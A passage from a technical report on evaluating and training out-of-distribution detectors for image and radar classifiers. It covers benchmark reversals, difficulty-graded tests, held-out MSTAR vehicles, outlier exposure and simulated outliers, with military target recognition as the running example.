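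Tajwar and colleagues explain the reversals with two invented datasets of points on a plane, where the known data form two groups. In the first, the outliers are far from both groups and from the classifier's boundary between them. The classifier is extremely confident about such points, so its confidence score rates every outlier as more familiar than every known point, an AUROC of 0%. A detector that measures distance to the training data scores 100%. In the second, the outliers are close to the boundary, near a few stray known points, and the confidence score reaches 100% while the distance score reaches only 32.5%. Which detector is better depends on where the novelties fall, which a military developer doesn't know in advance.

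The amount of training data can reverse a ranking too. When Tajwar and colleagues trained on only a tenth of the known data, Mahalanobis distance beat ODIN on 3 pairs instead of 12. They attribute this to the method's need to estimate the spread of the data, which takes many examples to do well. This matters for radar because public radar sets are small and some military classifiers have only a handful of images for each vehicle.

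OpenOOD v1.5 extended the comparison to about 40 methods and four known datasets. It divides the outliers into near and far groups. Zhang and colleagues concluded in 2023 that no method was best throughout. Four of the scores they tested on standard networks illustrate the problem:

| AUROC for each score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
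| Largest confidence | 88% | 91% | 76% | 85% |
| Distance to nearest training images | 91% | 93% | 71% | 90% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84% | 90% | 55% | 74% |
| ASH (trims the network's internal signals first) | 75% | 78% | 78% | 96% |

ASH is the worst of the four detectors on CIFAR-10 and the best on ImageNet-1K, so a developer who read only the CIFAR-10 results would have rejected the detector that works best on the larger dataset. On ImageNet-1K, the distance to the nearest training images is better than the largest confidence at detecting far outliers but worse at detecting near ones.

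Zhang and colleagues defined "near" outliers differently for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K. For CIFAR-10, they grouped outliers by content, counting other photographs of objects as near and digits, textures and scenes as far. ImageNet-1K covers too much for that, so they grouped its outlier sets by how badly detectors did on them. Detectors therefore do worse on ImageNet's near outliers by definition. SSB-hard also makes up half of that group's average, and Bitterwolf and colleagues found known objects in 41.6% of the SSB-hard images they checked, so some of the apparent difficulty is probably due to contamination.

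Zhang and colleagues also ran a version of the benchmark that is closer to a military problem. It adds blurred, drawn and newly collected images of known classes to the test and counts them as known, so a detector must accept a blurry image of a dog but flag an unfamiliar animal. This was a significant challenge for all the methods. The same difficulty arises with a tank in snow or seen from an unusual angle, if the force wants the classifier to keep identifying it.

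### Difficulty as a scale

If scores depend so heavily on the outliers, a tester can measure that dependence instead of averaging over it. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, built tests with 11 levels of difficulty. They began with thousands of classes outside ImageNet-1K and removed those that overlapped with known ones. For each remaining class, they ran 150 images through a classifier and averaged its confidence. The classifier cannot label these images correctly, so high confidence means the class is hard to detect. They sorted the classes by this average, took groups of 1,000 from the easiest to the hardest, and tested the detector on 50 fresh images per class.

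Galil and colleagues did this for 525 publicly available classifiers, mostly using the highest class confidence as the score. Detection worsened at each step and was near chance at the hardest level. Most outlier classes were among the easiest for at least one network and among the hardest for another, so difficulty usually depended on both the class and the network. A tester therefore can't expect one list of hard vehicles to challenge every detector equally.

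A few classes were hard for most or all of the networks. The viceroy butterfly looks so much like the monarch, a known class, that every network classified more than half of the viceroys as monarchs. Scientists believe the two species evolved to mimic each other, which deters the predators they share. Military decoys also work by looking like something else.

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured an outlier's difficulty by its distance from the closest known image, without using the detector's own confidence. They described each image with CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, and split the description into content and style. They measured distance separately for each and divided both scales into eight levels, which sorted the outliers into as many as 64 groups.

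For most of the eight detectors tested, the AUROC rose by nearly 40 percentage points from the smallest shift in content to the largest. Two detectors, GradNorm and RankFeat, hardly responded to content. Changes in style made little difference among ordinary photographs, but extreme styles such as paper cut-outs often made computer-generated images easier to flag, even though these detectors are not supposed to respond to style.

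A single AUROC therefore partly measures how far the tester's outliers were from the known classes. Scores at several distances would be more useful because a military user could at least ask which distance a new vehicle is likely to fall at. That requires a distance measure suited to radar, which CLIP was not trained to provide. An intelligence analyst might guess that a modified T-72 is close and a new drone carrier far away, but the analyst's sense of similarity may differ from the network's.

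### Held-out vehicles in MSTAR

The usual test in radar research holds out some of the vehicle classes in the MSTAR dataset. Its ten classes are the 2S1 howitzer, the BMP-2, BRDM-2, BTR-60 and BTR-70 armoured vehicles, the D7 bulldozer, the T-62 and T-72 tanks, the ZIL-131 truck and the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun. The same test can be applied to radio signals by holding out individual transmitters.

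The test avoids the problem of outliers from a different sensor, but only by keeping all other conditions the same too. The public images show vehicles mostly on open ground, viewed by the radar from a few fixed elevation angles. A detector is therefore never tested on vehicles, known or unfamiliar, that are under trees, in a town or obscured by jamming.

Some methods may even benefit from this uniformity. *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* proposes subtracting the network's description of each training chip from that of the new chip to cancel the background clutter they share. This assumes that the radar recorded similar scenes, as it did for MSTAR. A chip from another country may have clutter that does not cancel.

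With only ten classes, results depend heavily on which ones the researcher holds out. There are 252 ways to choose five known vehicles out of ten, and a published result may cover only one or two. *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* demonstrated the effect in 2024 by swapping the known and held-out vehicles. A classifier trained on the 2S1, BMP-2, BRDM-2, BTR-60 and BTR-70 gave clearly lower confidence to the other five vehicles, so its highest confidence in any class worked fairly well as a novelty score. When the classifier was trained on the other five instead, the two groups became much harder to separate. The radar, the network design and the score were the same both times. One possible reason is that a network needs only coarse features to tell a bulldozer from a truck or a tank, and those features do not distinguish a BTR-70 from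 the vehicles in the training data.

The threshold drift mentioned in the first section depends, according to the same work, on both the number and the type of unknown classes. A simple calculation makes this plausible. Suppose the novelty scores of known chips follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and those of an unfamiliar vehicle follow the same curve centred on 3. The threshold with the fewest errors then depends on what the tester assumes about the unfamiliar vehicles:

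| Unfamiliar chips in the test | Best threshold | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many as known chips, scores centred on 3 | 1.5 | 7% | 7% |
| One for every ten known chips, scores centred on 3 | 2.3 | 1% | 23% |
| As many as known chips, scores centred on 1.5 | 0.75 | 23% | 23% |

If a developer tunes the threshold to 1.5 on the distant vehicle and an adversary then fields the closer one, the detector misses half of the closer vehicle's chips. Setting the threshold from known data alone, as conformal methods do, prevents the unknown vehicles from influencing it but does not establish the miss rate.

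Swapping the MSTAR halves hardly moved the best threshold, even though separation became much worse. A stable threshold therefore does not show that a detector is coping with new vehicles. The researchers also found each best threshold using the correct answers for all 3,502 test images, which nobody has in the field.

A radar developer could adapt OD-test to MSTAR by training on eight vehicle types, tuning on a ninth and testing on the tenth. There are 90 ways to choose the tuning and test types, and the spread of the 90 results would be more informative than a single average. The test would still cover only ten vehicle types, all recorded decades ago.

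### Ships as outliers against the sea

Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026), in *GEPC*, used a larger collection of radar images and defined novelty quite differently. They cut high-resolution images of the sea into square patches, then treated patches that showed only sea clutter as known data and any patch with at least one ship or wake as an outlier.

Rouzoumka and colleagues' detector uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to generate images by removing noise. The detector adds noise to a patch, then flips, rotates or slightly shifts it, and checks whether the network's predictions change in the corresponding way. It treats large inconsistencies as signs of novelty. Although the network was trained on ordinary photographs of scenes, not on radar, they report strong separation between ships and sea, and maps of the inconsistencies highlight the ships and wakes.

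This result is useful for finding ships, but in a system that recognises ships, ships would be the known data. The novelty would be a type of vessel that the classifier had never learned, and finding something bright on a fairly uniform sea does not test for that. The experiment corresponds to the early search for candidate objects in the radar system described earlier. Another tester could use the same images with calm water as the known data and rough water as the novelty, but the result would be weak evidence of how well a detector finds ships or unfamiliar types of vessel.

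This choice can greatly affect the score. On photographs, the detector's AUROC ranged from 55% to 100% across nine pairs of datasets. The lowest score, barely better than guessing, came from using CIFAR-10 as the known data and CIFAR-100 as the outliers. Zhang and colleagues note that both datasets come from the same larger collection of images, so they differ mainly in the objects they show. That makes this pair the most like a held-out-class test. Detecting an unfamiliar frigate among known frigates would probably be more like this case than like detecting a ship on open water.

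### What a good or bad score is worth

A detector's failures on simple tests are more informative than its successes. Bitterwolf and colleagues published NINCO with 17 sets of very simple artificial images that any good detector should flag. They suggest counting a set as failed if the detector misses more than 10% of its images at a 5% false alarm rate. One detector, which combined Mahalanobis distance with a ConvNeXt network, had a good average on NINCO but accepted every plain black, white and grey image as known. A broken camera or a covered lens could easily produce such images. Mahalanobis distance failed several of these tests with at least 21 of the 26 networks tried, and so did two other methods that often do well on natural photographs.

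A radar developer could prepare similar tests in a day, using blank chips, saturated chips and pure noise. If a detector accepts them as tanks, the developer can fix the fault before paying for a flight campaign. Passing these tests is weak evidence that a detector would reject a decoy, because decoys are designed to look like real targets. Borrowed datasets are also inexpensive, and their results are repeatable enough to settle disputes. If researchers claim that a new method is an improvement, others can run it on the same images as 40 earlier methods.

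The evidence on rankings is more mixed. Galil and colleagues found that the best networks kept roughly the same order from easy outliers to hard ones, as long as the scoring method stayed the same. Someone choosing between networks for one known dataset may therefore need to test only a few levels of difficulty. Changing the scoring method changed the order. Switching from the largest class confidence to ODIN improved one network's AUROC by 0.4% at the easiest level and 9% at the hardest, but made other networks worse.

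A classifier's ordinary accuracy is another rough guide to how well it detects novelties. Across the 525 networks, the rank correlation between accuracy and detection performance was between 0.6 and 0.73 at most levels. Among the most accurate fifth, the ones a buyer would consider, it fell to between 0.34 and 0.43.

Detector rankings carry over much less well to new known data. In the table above, such a change moved ASH from last to first. A ranking based on photographs is therefore a poor basis for choosing a radar detector, and one based on MSTAR may not hold for a force with 50 vehicle types and different terrain. That force would do better to test the leading detectors on its own known data, holding out its own vehicle types in turn.

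A ranking of detectors that holds as outliers get harder still doesn't show how many each detector will miss. In Galil and colleagues' tests that used the largest confidence as the score, one network led at every level of difficulty, but it detected outliers less well as they became harder. A buyer could have correctly picked this network from the easy levels and still badly misjudged how many of the hard outliers it would miss.

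## Training a detector on stand-in outliers

The tests so far used stand-in outliers to score a finished detector or, at most, to tune it. Outlier exposure uses them earlier, while training the classifier. The developer trains it to label the known images correctly and, at the same time, to give low-confidence predictions for a collection of outliers. The developer hopes the classifier will then also have low confidence on other outliers, including those an adversary will supply.

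Researchers had already trained networks to give low confidence to unfamiliar inputs when Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) named the method in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. They used large, varied collections of real data as training outliers and kept the test outliers out of both training and tuning. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) applies a version of the method to road scenes.

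### How the loss lowers confidence

A classifier learns by reducing its loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the ones the developer wants. In outlier exposure the loss has two parts:

loss = average of −log f_y(x) over known images + λ × average of H(U; f(x′)) over outliers

Here f_y(x) is the classifier's confidence in the correct class y of a known image x. H(U; f(x′)) is the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution over the k classes and the classifier's output for an outlier x′. It equals −(1/k) times the sum of the logarithms of all k confidences. The weight λ determines how much the outliers count, and Hendrycks and colleagues set it to 0.5 for images.

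Suppose a classifier for seven vehicle types is trained on an image of a ship and gives 94% confidence to "T-72" and 1% to each of the other six types. The outlier part of the loss is then 3.96, using natural logarithms. Its lowest possible value is 1.95, reached when every type gets one-seventh, or 14.3%. Training therefore lowers the confidence in "T-72" and raises the other six. If the novelty score is one minus the largest confidence, the ship's score can rise from 0.06 to 0.86. Training on real T-72 images has the opposite effect, because their loss is only 0.06 at 94% confidence in the correct type, compared with 1.95 at 14.3%.

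The classifier can reduce both parts of the loss at once by finding a feature that separates the known images from the outliers. The loss doesn't determine which feature it uses, which could be the shape of a hull or the texture of the water around it.

Later variants keep the outliers and change the penalty. Yao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, mostly use one that replaces confidence with an "energy" score, the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the classifier's raw outputs. It penalises known images that score below one limit and outliers that score above another. Some developers add an extra output for "none of these". Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2024), in *Margin-bounded Confidence Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, add a term meant to penalise outliers that receive more confidence than known images, because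 ordinary exposure still left considerable overlap between the scores of CIFAR-100 photographs and iSUN scenes. Other methods generate artificial outliers for training.

### Evidence that the effect reaches unseen outliers

Hendrycks and colleagues trained classifiers on five image datasets and then fine-tuned copies of them with exposure. The training outliers were photographs from the web for the three datasets of very small images, and photographs from about 22,000 ImageNet classes for the other two. They tested each classifier on several outlier sets that it had not seen, with the largest class confidence as the score:

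| Known data | AUROC without exposure | AUROC with exposure | False alarm rate without exposure | False alarm rate with exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 98.0% | 100.0% | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% | 97.8% | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1% | 87.9% | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64.9% | 92.2% | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 66.5% | 90.6% | 63.5% | 28.2% |

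The false alarm rates are for thresholds at which the detector catches 95% of the outliers.

Training the house-number classifier with natural photographs as outliers also made it better at flagging letters and icons such as emojis, which is good evidence that the training transfers to other kinds of outliers. For icons, the false alarm rate fell from 11.4% to 0.3%.

Transfer was weaker when the test outliers resembled the known data. Hendrycks and colleagues also applied exposure to a density-based detector trained on CIFAR-10. Without exposure, the detector scored house numbers as more familiar than CIFAR-10 photographs, and its AUROC was 16%. Exposure raised the AUROC to 76%. When the test outliers were CIFAR-100 photographs, exposure raised the AUROC only from 52% to 69%, and the detector still had to flag 90% of the known images to catch 95% of the outliers.

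The choice of training outliers also mattered. Adding noise to known images did not work, because the network memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else. A CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved when its training outliers came from the ten classes of CIFAR-10. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Hendrycks and colleagues varied the number of CIFAR-100 classes in the outlier set and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots the share of flags that are correct against the share of outliers caught. The area was 78.5% with ten classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50. The number of images mattered less, and 50,000 web photographs worked almost as well as a much larger set.

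Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) found in *Exposing Outlier Exposure* that even fewer images can be enough in a simpler task, where one class is known and all others are anomalies. An ordinary two-class classifier trained with 256 random photographs as outliers outperformed the best earlier methods on ImageNet. A single well-chosen photograph gave an AUROC of 79.3%, but a developer without examples of the real novelties has no obvious way to choose such a photograph.

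Random photographs were not very informative outliers when the known images showed textures or manufactured parts, where an anomaly may be a damaged screw. A modified T-72 among ordinary ones seems more like the damaged screw than like a bird among airplanes, so randomly downloaded outliers would probably not help a radar developer much.

Liznerski and colleagues got better results from one-class methods than from an ordinary classifier when they had fewer than 32 outliers, or uninformative ones. An ordinary classifier draws a boundary between the known images and the outliers, and accepts everything on the known side, including regions that contain no data. Their one-class method pulls the descriptions of known images towards a central point and pushes those of the outliers away. It flags new images by their distance from that point, so it depends less on having outliers on every side of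 the known images.

### Ships as training outliers for a vehicle classifier

An experiment with military radar images shows how far the effect extends when the novelty is another vehicle. Nathan Inkawhich of the Air Force Research Laboratory collected about 100,000 unlabelled radar chips from eight public sources for *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition*. About 90% of the chips show ships or similar targets. One source covers civilian vehicles, but none of the chips shows an MSTAR vehicle.

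Inkawhich first used these chips to train a feature extractor, a network that describes each chip by 512 numbers. He trained it without labels to give similar descriptions to two altered copies of the same chip and different descriptions to different chips. He then froze it and trained a small classifier on its output to recognise seven randomly chosen MSTAR vehicles, using 1 to 25 images of each.

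He trained this classifier both with and without the 100,000 chips as exposure outliers, again with λ at 0.5. Both versions used the same frozen extractor, so the difference between their scores is due to exposure. The test outliers were the other three MSTAR vehicles, three sets of simulated vehicles with different backgrounds, random noise and handwritten digits. The results are averages over 250 runs, here with 25 images per known vehicle:

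| Test outliers | AUROC without exposure | AUROC with exposure | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out MSTAR vehicles | 81.7% | 84.0% | 2.3 |
| Simulated vehicles, road background | 68.3% | 97.3% | 29.0 |
| Simulated vehicles, "medium" background | 61.2% | 93.6% | 32.4 |
| Simulated vehicles, grass background | 52.5% | 87.2% | 34.7 |
| Random noise | 21.3% | 99.5% | 78.2 |
| Handwritten digits | 22.2% | 95.8% | 73.6 |
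| Average of the six | 51.2% | 92.9% | 41.7 |

Less than 1% of the total gain from exposure comes from the held-out vehicles, the only real vehicles among the outliers. Noise and handwritten digits account for 61%, and the simulated vehicles for 38%. Those gains are why, on average, exposure appears to turn a detector no better than chance into a very good one.

If known and novel scores follow bell curves of equal width, the AUROCs of 81.7% and 84.0% on held-out vehicles correspond to missing roughly 64% and 59% of those vehicles at a false alarm rate of 5%. A buyer who saw only the 92.9% average would expect to miss about 33%.

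Exposure did correct a serious fault. The original classifier's AUROC of 21.3% on noise means that it was usually more confident on noise than on real vehicles. Inkawhich calls this surprising and leaves the explanation to later work. A developer would want the correction even if exposure did not improve the detection of new vehicles.

Adding images of known vehicles improved detection of unfamiliar ones much more than exposure did. Without exposure, going from 10 to 25 images per class raised the AUROC on held-out vehicles from 70.2% to 81.7%. Exposure added at most 6 points, with 10 images per class.

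The gain may be small because the loss does not determine which feature the classifier uses. Most of the training outliers show ships, and they come from other sensors at other resolutions. The classifier could satisfy the loss by assigning high confidence only to chips with the general look of MSTAR. That would separate out noise, digits and simulated images, but not a held-out MSTAR vehicle, which has the same look. The frozen extractor may also be responsible, since exposure could not add features to it that distinguish one armoured vehicle from another. The experiment does not show which explanation is right.

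Hendrycks and colleagues had seen something similar with text. When the training outliers differed from the known text in superficial ways, the network could learn those differences instead, and the detector was weaker. Making the outliers look more like the known text improved detection significantly. The radar equivalent would be outliers that the same radar recorded over the same kind of ground, such as civilian trucks parked on the test range.

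### A new angle or a new vehicle

Inkawhich also tested whether the detector would accept known vehicles seen from a new angle. He trained on images from an elevation of 17° and compared the scores of known vehicles at 15°, known vehicles at 30° and held-out vehicles. According to *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), a higher elevation can alter radar signatures, in part because it shortens the targets' shadows.

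The detector separated known vehicles at 15° from held-out vehicles fairly well. It could not do the same for known vehicles at 30°, because it gave both them and the held-out vehicles low confidence. Catching unfamiliar vehicles therefore means also flagging most of the known ones at 30°, and an operator who wants to keep using the classifier at that angle has to let many unfamiliar vehicles pass. Inkawhich concludes that this design cannot do both.

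An invented example shows how severe the trade-off can be. Suppose the novelty scores of known vehicles at the usual angle follow a bell curve centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Known vehicles at the new angle and unfamiliar vehicles both follow the same curve centred on 2. The operator can set the threshold to accept 80% of known vehicles at either angle:

| Angle at which the detector accepts 80% of known vehicles | Known vehicles flagged, usual angle | Known vehicles flagged, new angle | Unfamiliar vehicles missed |
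|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 20% | 88% | 12% |
| New | 0.2% | 20% | 80% |

No threshold can flag a larger share of the unfamiliar vehicles than of the known ones at the new angle, because the two groups have identical scores. The AUROC on held-out vehicles does not reveal this problem if all the known test images come from the usual angle. Collecting training images of known vehicles at 30° would help with that angle, but the force would also have to collect them for snow, camouflage nets and every other condition in which it wants to use the classifier.

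Exposure may make the labels that the system does release less reliable. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained one network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and another with exposure to photographs of other objects. They then tested how well each network named CIFAR-10 objects in other collections and in images that they altered with noise, blur, snow, fog and similar effects. Exposure reduced accuracy by over 10% across these tests, and it also reduced accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Li and colleagues attribute the losses to training the network to be unsure about a large and varied set of inputs.

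Other results show a smaller loss of accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues chose λ so that exposure would have a negligible effect on accuracy. In tests by Yao and colleagues, accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fell from 94.4% to 94.1%. In Inkawhich's experiments with 25 images per class, accuracy fell from 90.6% to 89.3% on ten vehicles at 15° and from 82.0% to 81.0% on four vehicles at 30°.

The difference may come from how the researchers trained their networks. Hendrycks and colleagues briefly fine-tuned classifiers that were already trained, and Inkawhich changed only a small classifier on top of a frozen network, whereas Li and colleagues trained the whole network for 100 passes through the data. Their result comes from one type of network and one set of known data, with three training runs per method, so 10% is not a general estimate of the loss. A developer can measure the loss directly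 by comparing the two versions of a classifier on known vehicles in changed conditions, rather than on ordinary test images.

### What more varied outliers can guarantee

Yao and colleagues give a theoretical argument for exposure. They prove an upper bound on a detector's error in service. The bound is a sum of several terms, and training can reduce some of them, such as the detector's errors on its training data. Others depend on the network's flexibility and the number of training examples.

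Training cannot reduce the distribution shift error. Yao and colleagues define this error as the largest disagreement between an ideal detector for real-world inputs and any detector that does as well as possible on the training mixture of known data and outliers. Detectors that meet this standard are equally good on the mixture, so more training on it provides no basis for choosing those closer to the ideal.

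Their second theorem is that a more diverse set of outliers gives a bound that is lower or the same. "More diverse" here means that the new set covers everything in the old one and some further classes. Any detector that handles the larger set perfectly also handles the smaller one perfectly, so adding classes can only remove detectors from the comparison. The worst detector left therefore cannot be worse than before.

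A simple case shows when this helps. Suppose a sensor returns one number, known inputs lie between 0 and 1, and a detector flags everything above a cut-off. If the training outliers lie between 3 and 4, every cut-off from 1 to 3 separates them perfectly from the known inputs. The worst, 3, misses all novelties between 1 and 3. Adding outliers between 6 and 7 makes the set more diverse by the definition, but the worst cut-off is still 3. Adding outliers between 1.5 and 2 lowers the worst cut-off to 1.5.

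The theorem applies to both additions because it guarantees only that the bound will not rise. It doesn't show which further classes will lower the bound, and it can't be used to rank two sets when neither contains the other, so it can't help a developer choose between 50 types of ship and 20 types of tractor.

Yao and colleagues also assume that the training outliers are a subset of the novelties the detector could meet, and that training works well enough to make the other errors small. The bound applies to one mixture of known and novel inputs, but an opponent can change the mixture.

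Their experiments support the general claim about diversity. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, detection remained relatively stable when they reduced the number of training outliers but kept all 1,000 outlier classes. Detection became significantly worse when they reduced the number of classes but kept the number of images fixed. For a military developer, this suggests that collecting a few images each of many vehicles is a better use of time than collecting many images of a few vehicles.

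More demanding tests give a less favourable picture of exposure. The rates below are the shares of outliers missed at a threshold that accepts 95% of known images:

| Known data and test outliers | Miss rate without exposure | Miss rate with exposure |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, six outlier sets | 59.0% | 9.7% |
| CIFAR-100, six outlier sets | 80.3% | 19.5% |
| ImageNet-200, near outliers | 70.4% | 59.1% |
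| ImageNet-200, far outliers | 54.5% | 55.0% |

On ImageNet-200, which has 200 ImageNet classes as the known data, exposure helped with near outliers but not with far ones, and the detector still missed 59% of the near outliers. In Inkawhich's experiment, exposure helped with noise and digits but hardly at all with similar vehicles. The choice of training outliers may explain the difference. For ImageNet-200 they were the other 800 classes of ImageNet-1K, so the network could not separate them from the known images by the general look of the dataset and had to learn something about the objects. If that is right, a detector learns more about new vehicles from outliers recorded by the same sensor than from outliers from elsewhere, though it may then miss inputs that look nothing like either the known data or the training outliers.

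Yao and colleagues' own method, which blends pairs of training outliers into new ones, reduced the miss rate for far outliers to 48.6%. It missed 59.8% of near outliers, slightly more than ordinary exposure did.

### Whether low confidence means novelty

Li and colleagues argue that these detectors have a more basic problem than the choice of outliers. A confidence-based detector measures whether the classifier is unsure which known label to assign, and a distance-based detector measures whether the network's description of an input is unusual. Neither is the same as whether the input comes from outside the known data, and Li and colleagues built small examples in which these measurements give the wrong answer to that question.

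In one experiment, a network learned to tell automobiles from trucks and was then shown dogs. It classified many of the dogs as trucks, with the same range of confidence as for real trucks. In another experiment, a network learned to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. This task did not require features that separate cats from dogs, and the network's representations of the two overlapped almost entirely. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

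Detectors can also make the opposite error and flag a known image as novel because it is ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a good classifier should be unsure which label to give. Detectors based on confidence separated these known images from novel ones with an AUROC of only about 60%. A radar chip that shows two known vehicles side by side might cause the same false alarm.

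Li and colleagues also estimated how well any method could detect novel images using a given network's descriptions. They trained a simple classifier on descriptions of both known and novel images, which a real developer could not do, and tested it on further images from the same sets. Even with the largest network they tried, its error was more than 5% on a difficult ImageNet test. The best real detectors did considerably worse, mainly because they could not separate the relevant parts of the description from the irrelevant ones. The relevant parts also changed with the outliers. Choosing the parts that best revealed one outlier set improved detection of that set but worsened detection of two others.

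That last result is the most damaging for outlier exposure, which relies on the assumption that features that separate known data from one set of outliers will also help detect another. In Li and colleagues' own test, exposure improved detection on most of the outlier sets with new objects, but not on handwritten digits. They also object that a classifier trained this way still has only the known classes as outputs, so high uncertainty can mean either "one of these, but unclear which" or "none of these".

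Their critique is convincing as an argument against a guarantee, but less so as an argument against using exposure at all. Their automobile and dog examples involve networks trained only on known classes, whereas exposure can lead a network to learn further features if the developer doesn't freeze it. Exposure also helped when Hendrycks and colleagues tested icons that were very different from their training photographs. The two sides disagree mainly about how often such transfer happens, which neither can settle for a class of novelties that nobody has recorded.

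Li and colleagues consider an extra "anything else" output the most natural remedy, but it works only if the training outliers represent those the detector will encounter in use. They trained a network with keyboards and porcupines as the known classes, and cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class because they resemble cups, but it did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

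### When test outliers resemble training outliers

The keyboard and porcupine experiment also shows how a good score can mislead a developer. If the only test outliers had been bottles and cans, the detector would have seemed to recognise novelty in general. But it had learned what cups and skyscrapers look like, so the test measured how closely the new objects resembled them.

Inkawhich avoided this error by keeping the test outliers out of the 100,000 training chips. If he had instead held out a tenth of the ship images and tested on those, the exposed classifier would probably have scored close to 100%, but that score would have been almost no evidence of how it handles unfamiliar vehicles.

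Removing duplicate images does not fully solve the problem, because two different photographs can show the same kind of object. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2019) provide a cleaned set of 300,000 training outliers in *outlier exposure*, the public code repository for the method. They removed images that belong to the classes of CIFAR, their known data, or to those of Places and LSUN, two sets of scenes that they use as test outliers. A radar developer should likewise remove every image of a test vehicle from the training outliers, including images from other sensors, as well as images of close variants of the vehicle.

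The overlap may also come from a network that someone else trained. Li and colleagues compared 54 image classifiers and found that detection scores were sharply higher for some whose early training had included ImageNet-21K, a larger collection from which the test outliers came. Their accuracy on the known classes hardly differed. Liznerski and colleagues raise the same concern about networks trained on very large collections, although they cite a check on CLIP in which removing overlapping images made little difference on average. A force that buys a radar network trained on a supplier's private archive needs to know which vehicles the archive contains before it chooses vehicles as test outliers.

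Examples used for exposure can't also be used for testing, and the supply is limited. Suppose a force has recorded 59 kinds of unfamiliar vehicle, a random sample of the kinds it will meet. If it tests the detector on all 59 and the detector misses none, the force can be 95% confident that the detector would miss fewer than 5% of kinds. If it uses 30 for exposure and the detector misses none of the other 29, that bound rises to about 10%. Exposure may well improve the detector, but it leaves the force with fewer kinds for testing whether it has.

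The developer can rotate the vehicles, using each for exposure in some runs and for testing in others. Each run trains a slightly different detector, so the results describe the training method more directly than the detector that enters service. They would still show whether exposure to one group of vehicles helps with another. The developer could do the same with Inkawhich's collection by leaving out one of its eight sources at a time, although several contain only ships.

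## Simulated targets and generated outliers

A military that has no more recorded vehicles to use as outliers can generate outliers on a computer. In physical simulation, engineers describe an object and calculate the image or signal that a sensor would record from it. In learned generation, a neural network trained on existing data produces new examples. Simulation can represent a particular adversary vehicle if engineers know or can guess enough about it. Learned generation doesn't need such a description, but its outliers may not resemble anything an adversary will build.

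### From a 3D model to a radar image

*Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (Camus, Monteux and colleagues, 2026) describes a radar simulator developed with French defence funding. An engineer supplies a 3D model of a vehicle, made of small flat facets, and assigns each facet a material that determines how strongly it reflects radar. The simulator places the vehicle on a patch of ground and sends out a dense set of rays, which bounce between the facets and the ground. It calculates the echo that returns to the radar from the last facet each ray hits. It then combines the echoes into an ideal image, blurs it and adds noise to match a particular radar.

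The last stage involves little guesswork if the force uses its own radar. Most guesses about an unseen vehicle come at the start. Photographs may show the outline of a new tank but not its underside or the gap beneath its turret. These details matter because flat plates and corners, where two or three surfaces meet at right angles, dominate a vehicle's radar image. The materials are uncertain too, especially if the vehicle has a radar-absorbing coating. Engineers must also guess how crews will use the vehicle, such as whether they will fit external fuel tanks or leave the hatches open.

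The scattering calculation also adds errors. Exact methods are too slow for large datasets, so simulators trace rays instead. In its fast mode, Salsa also calculates the echoes from a single antenna position in the middle of the flight path, which leaves out effects that depend on the antenna's movement.

For radio emitters, almost the whole simulation can be a guess. A simulated wartime reserve mode is an analyst's idea of what an adversary might transmit.

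Images based on a wrong guess can still be useful, because a tank that nobody has built is novel to the classifier. But the detector's score then applies to that imaginary tank, not the real one. Generating many images doesn't solve this problem. Camus and colleagues generated 648,000 in less than four hours on one graphics card, but the images show only ten vehicles.

### Outliers generated from known data

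Learned generation often aims for outliers just beyond the known data, where a classifier most needs practice. One established method, virtual outlier synthesis (VOS), fits a bell-shaped distribution to the network's descriptions of each known class and draws outliers from its thin edges. Li and Zhang (2025), in *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, explore a wider area with an algorithm that works as follows:

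1. The network describes each known image as a point on a sphere with many dimensions, on which each class forms a cluster.
2. The algorithm picks two neighbouring clusters and starts halfway between their centres.
3. It scores how unfamiliar a point is by measuring the distance to the k-th nearest image in each of the two clusters and averaging the two distances.
4. It gives the point a random push and moves it over the sphere in small steps that bend towards higher scores.
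5. It accepts or rejects the new position. It always rejects a position that is much more likely than the starting point to belong to a known class.
6. It repeats the last two steps several times and saves the positions as outliers.

On a globe with a radius of 1, one class might be tightly clustered at a point on the equator and another 60° further east. The starting point, midway between them, is about 0.52 from each in a straight line, so its score is 0.52. At the north pole, the score would be 1.41. The positions saved along the way therefore range from slightly to very unfamiliar. Training then makes the network less likely to assign any of them to a known class.

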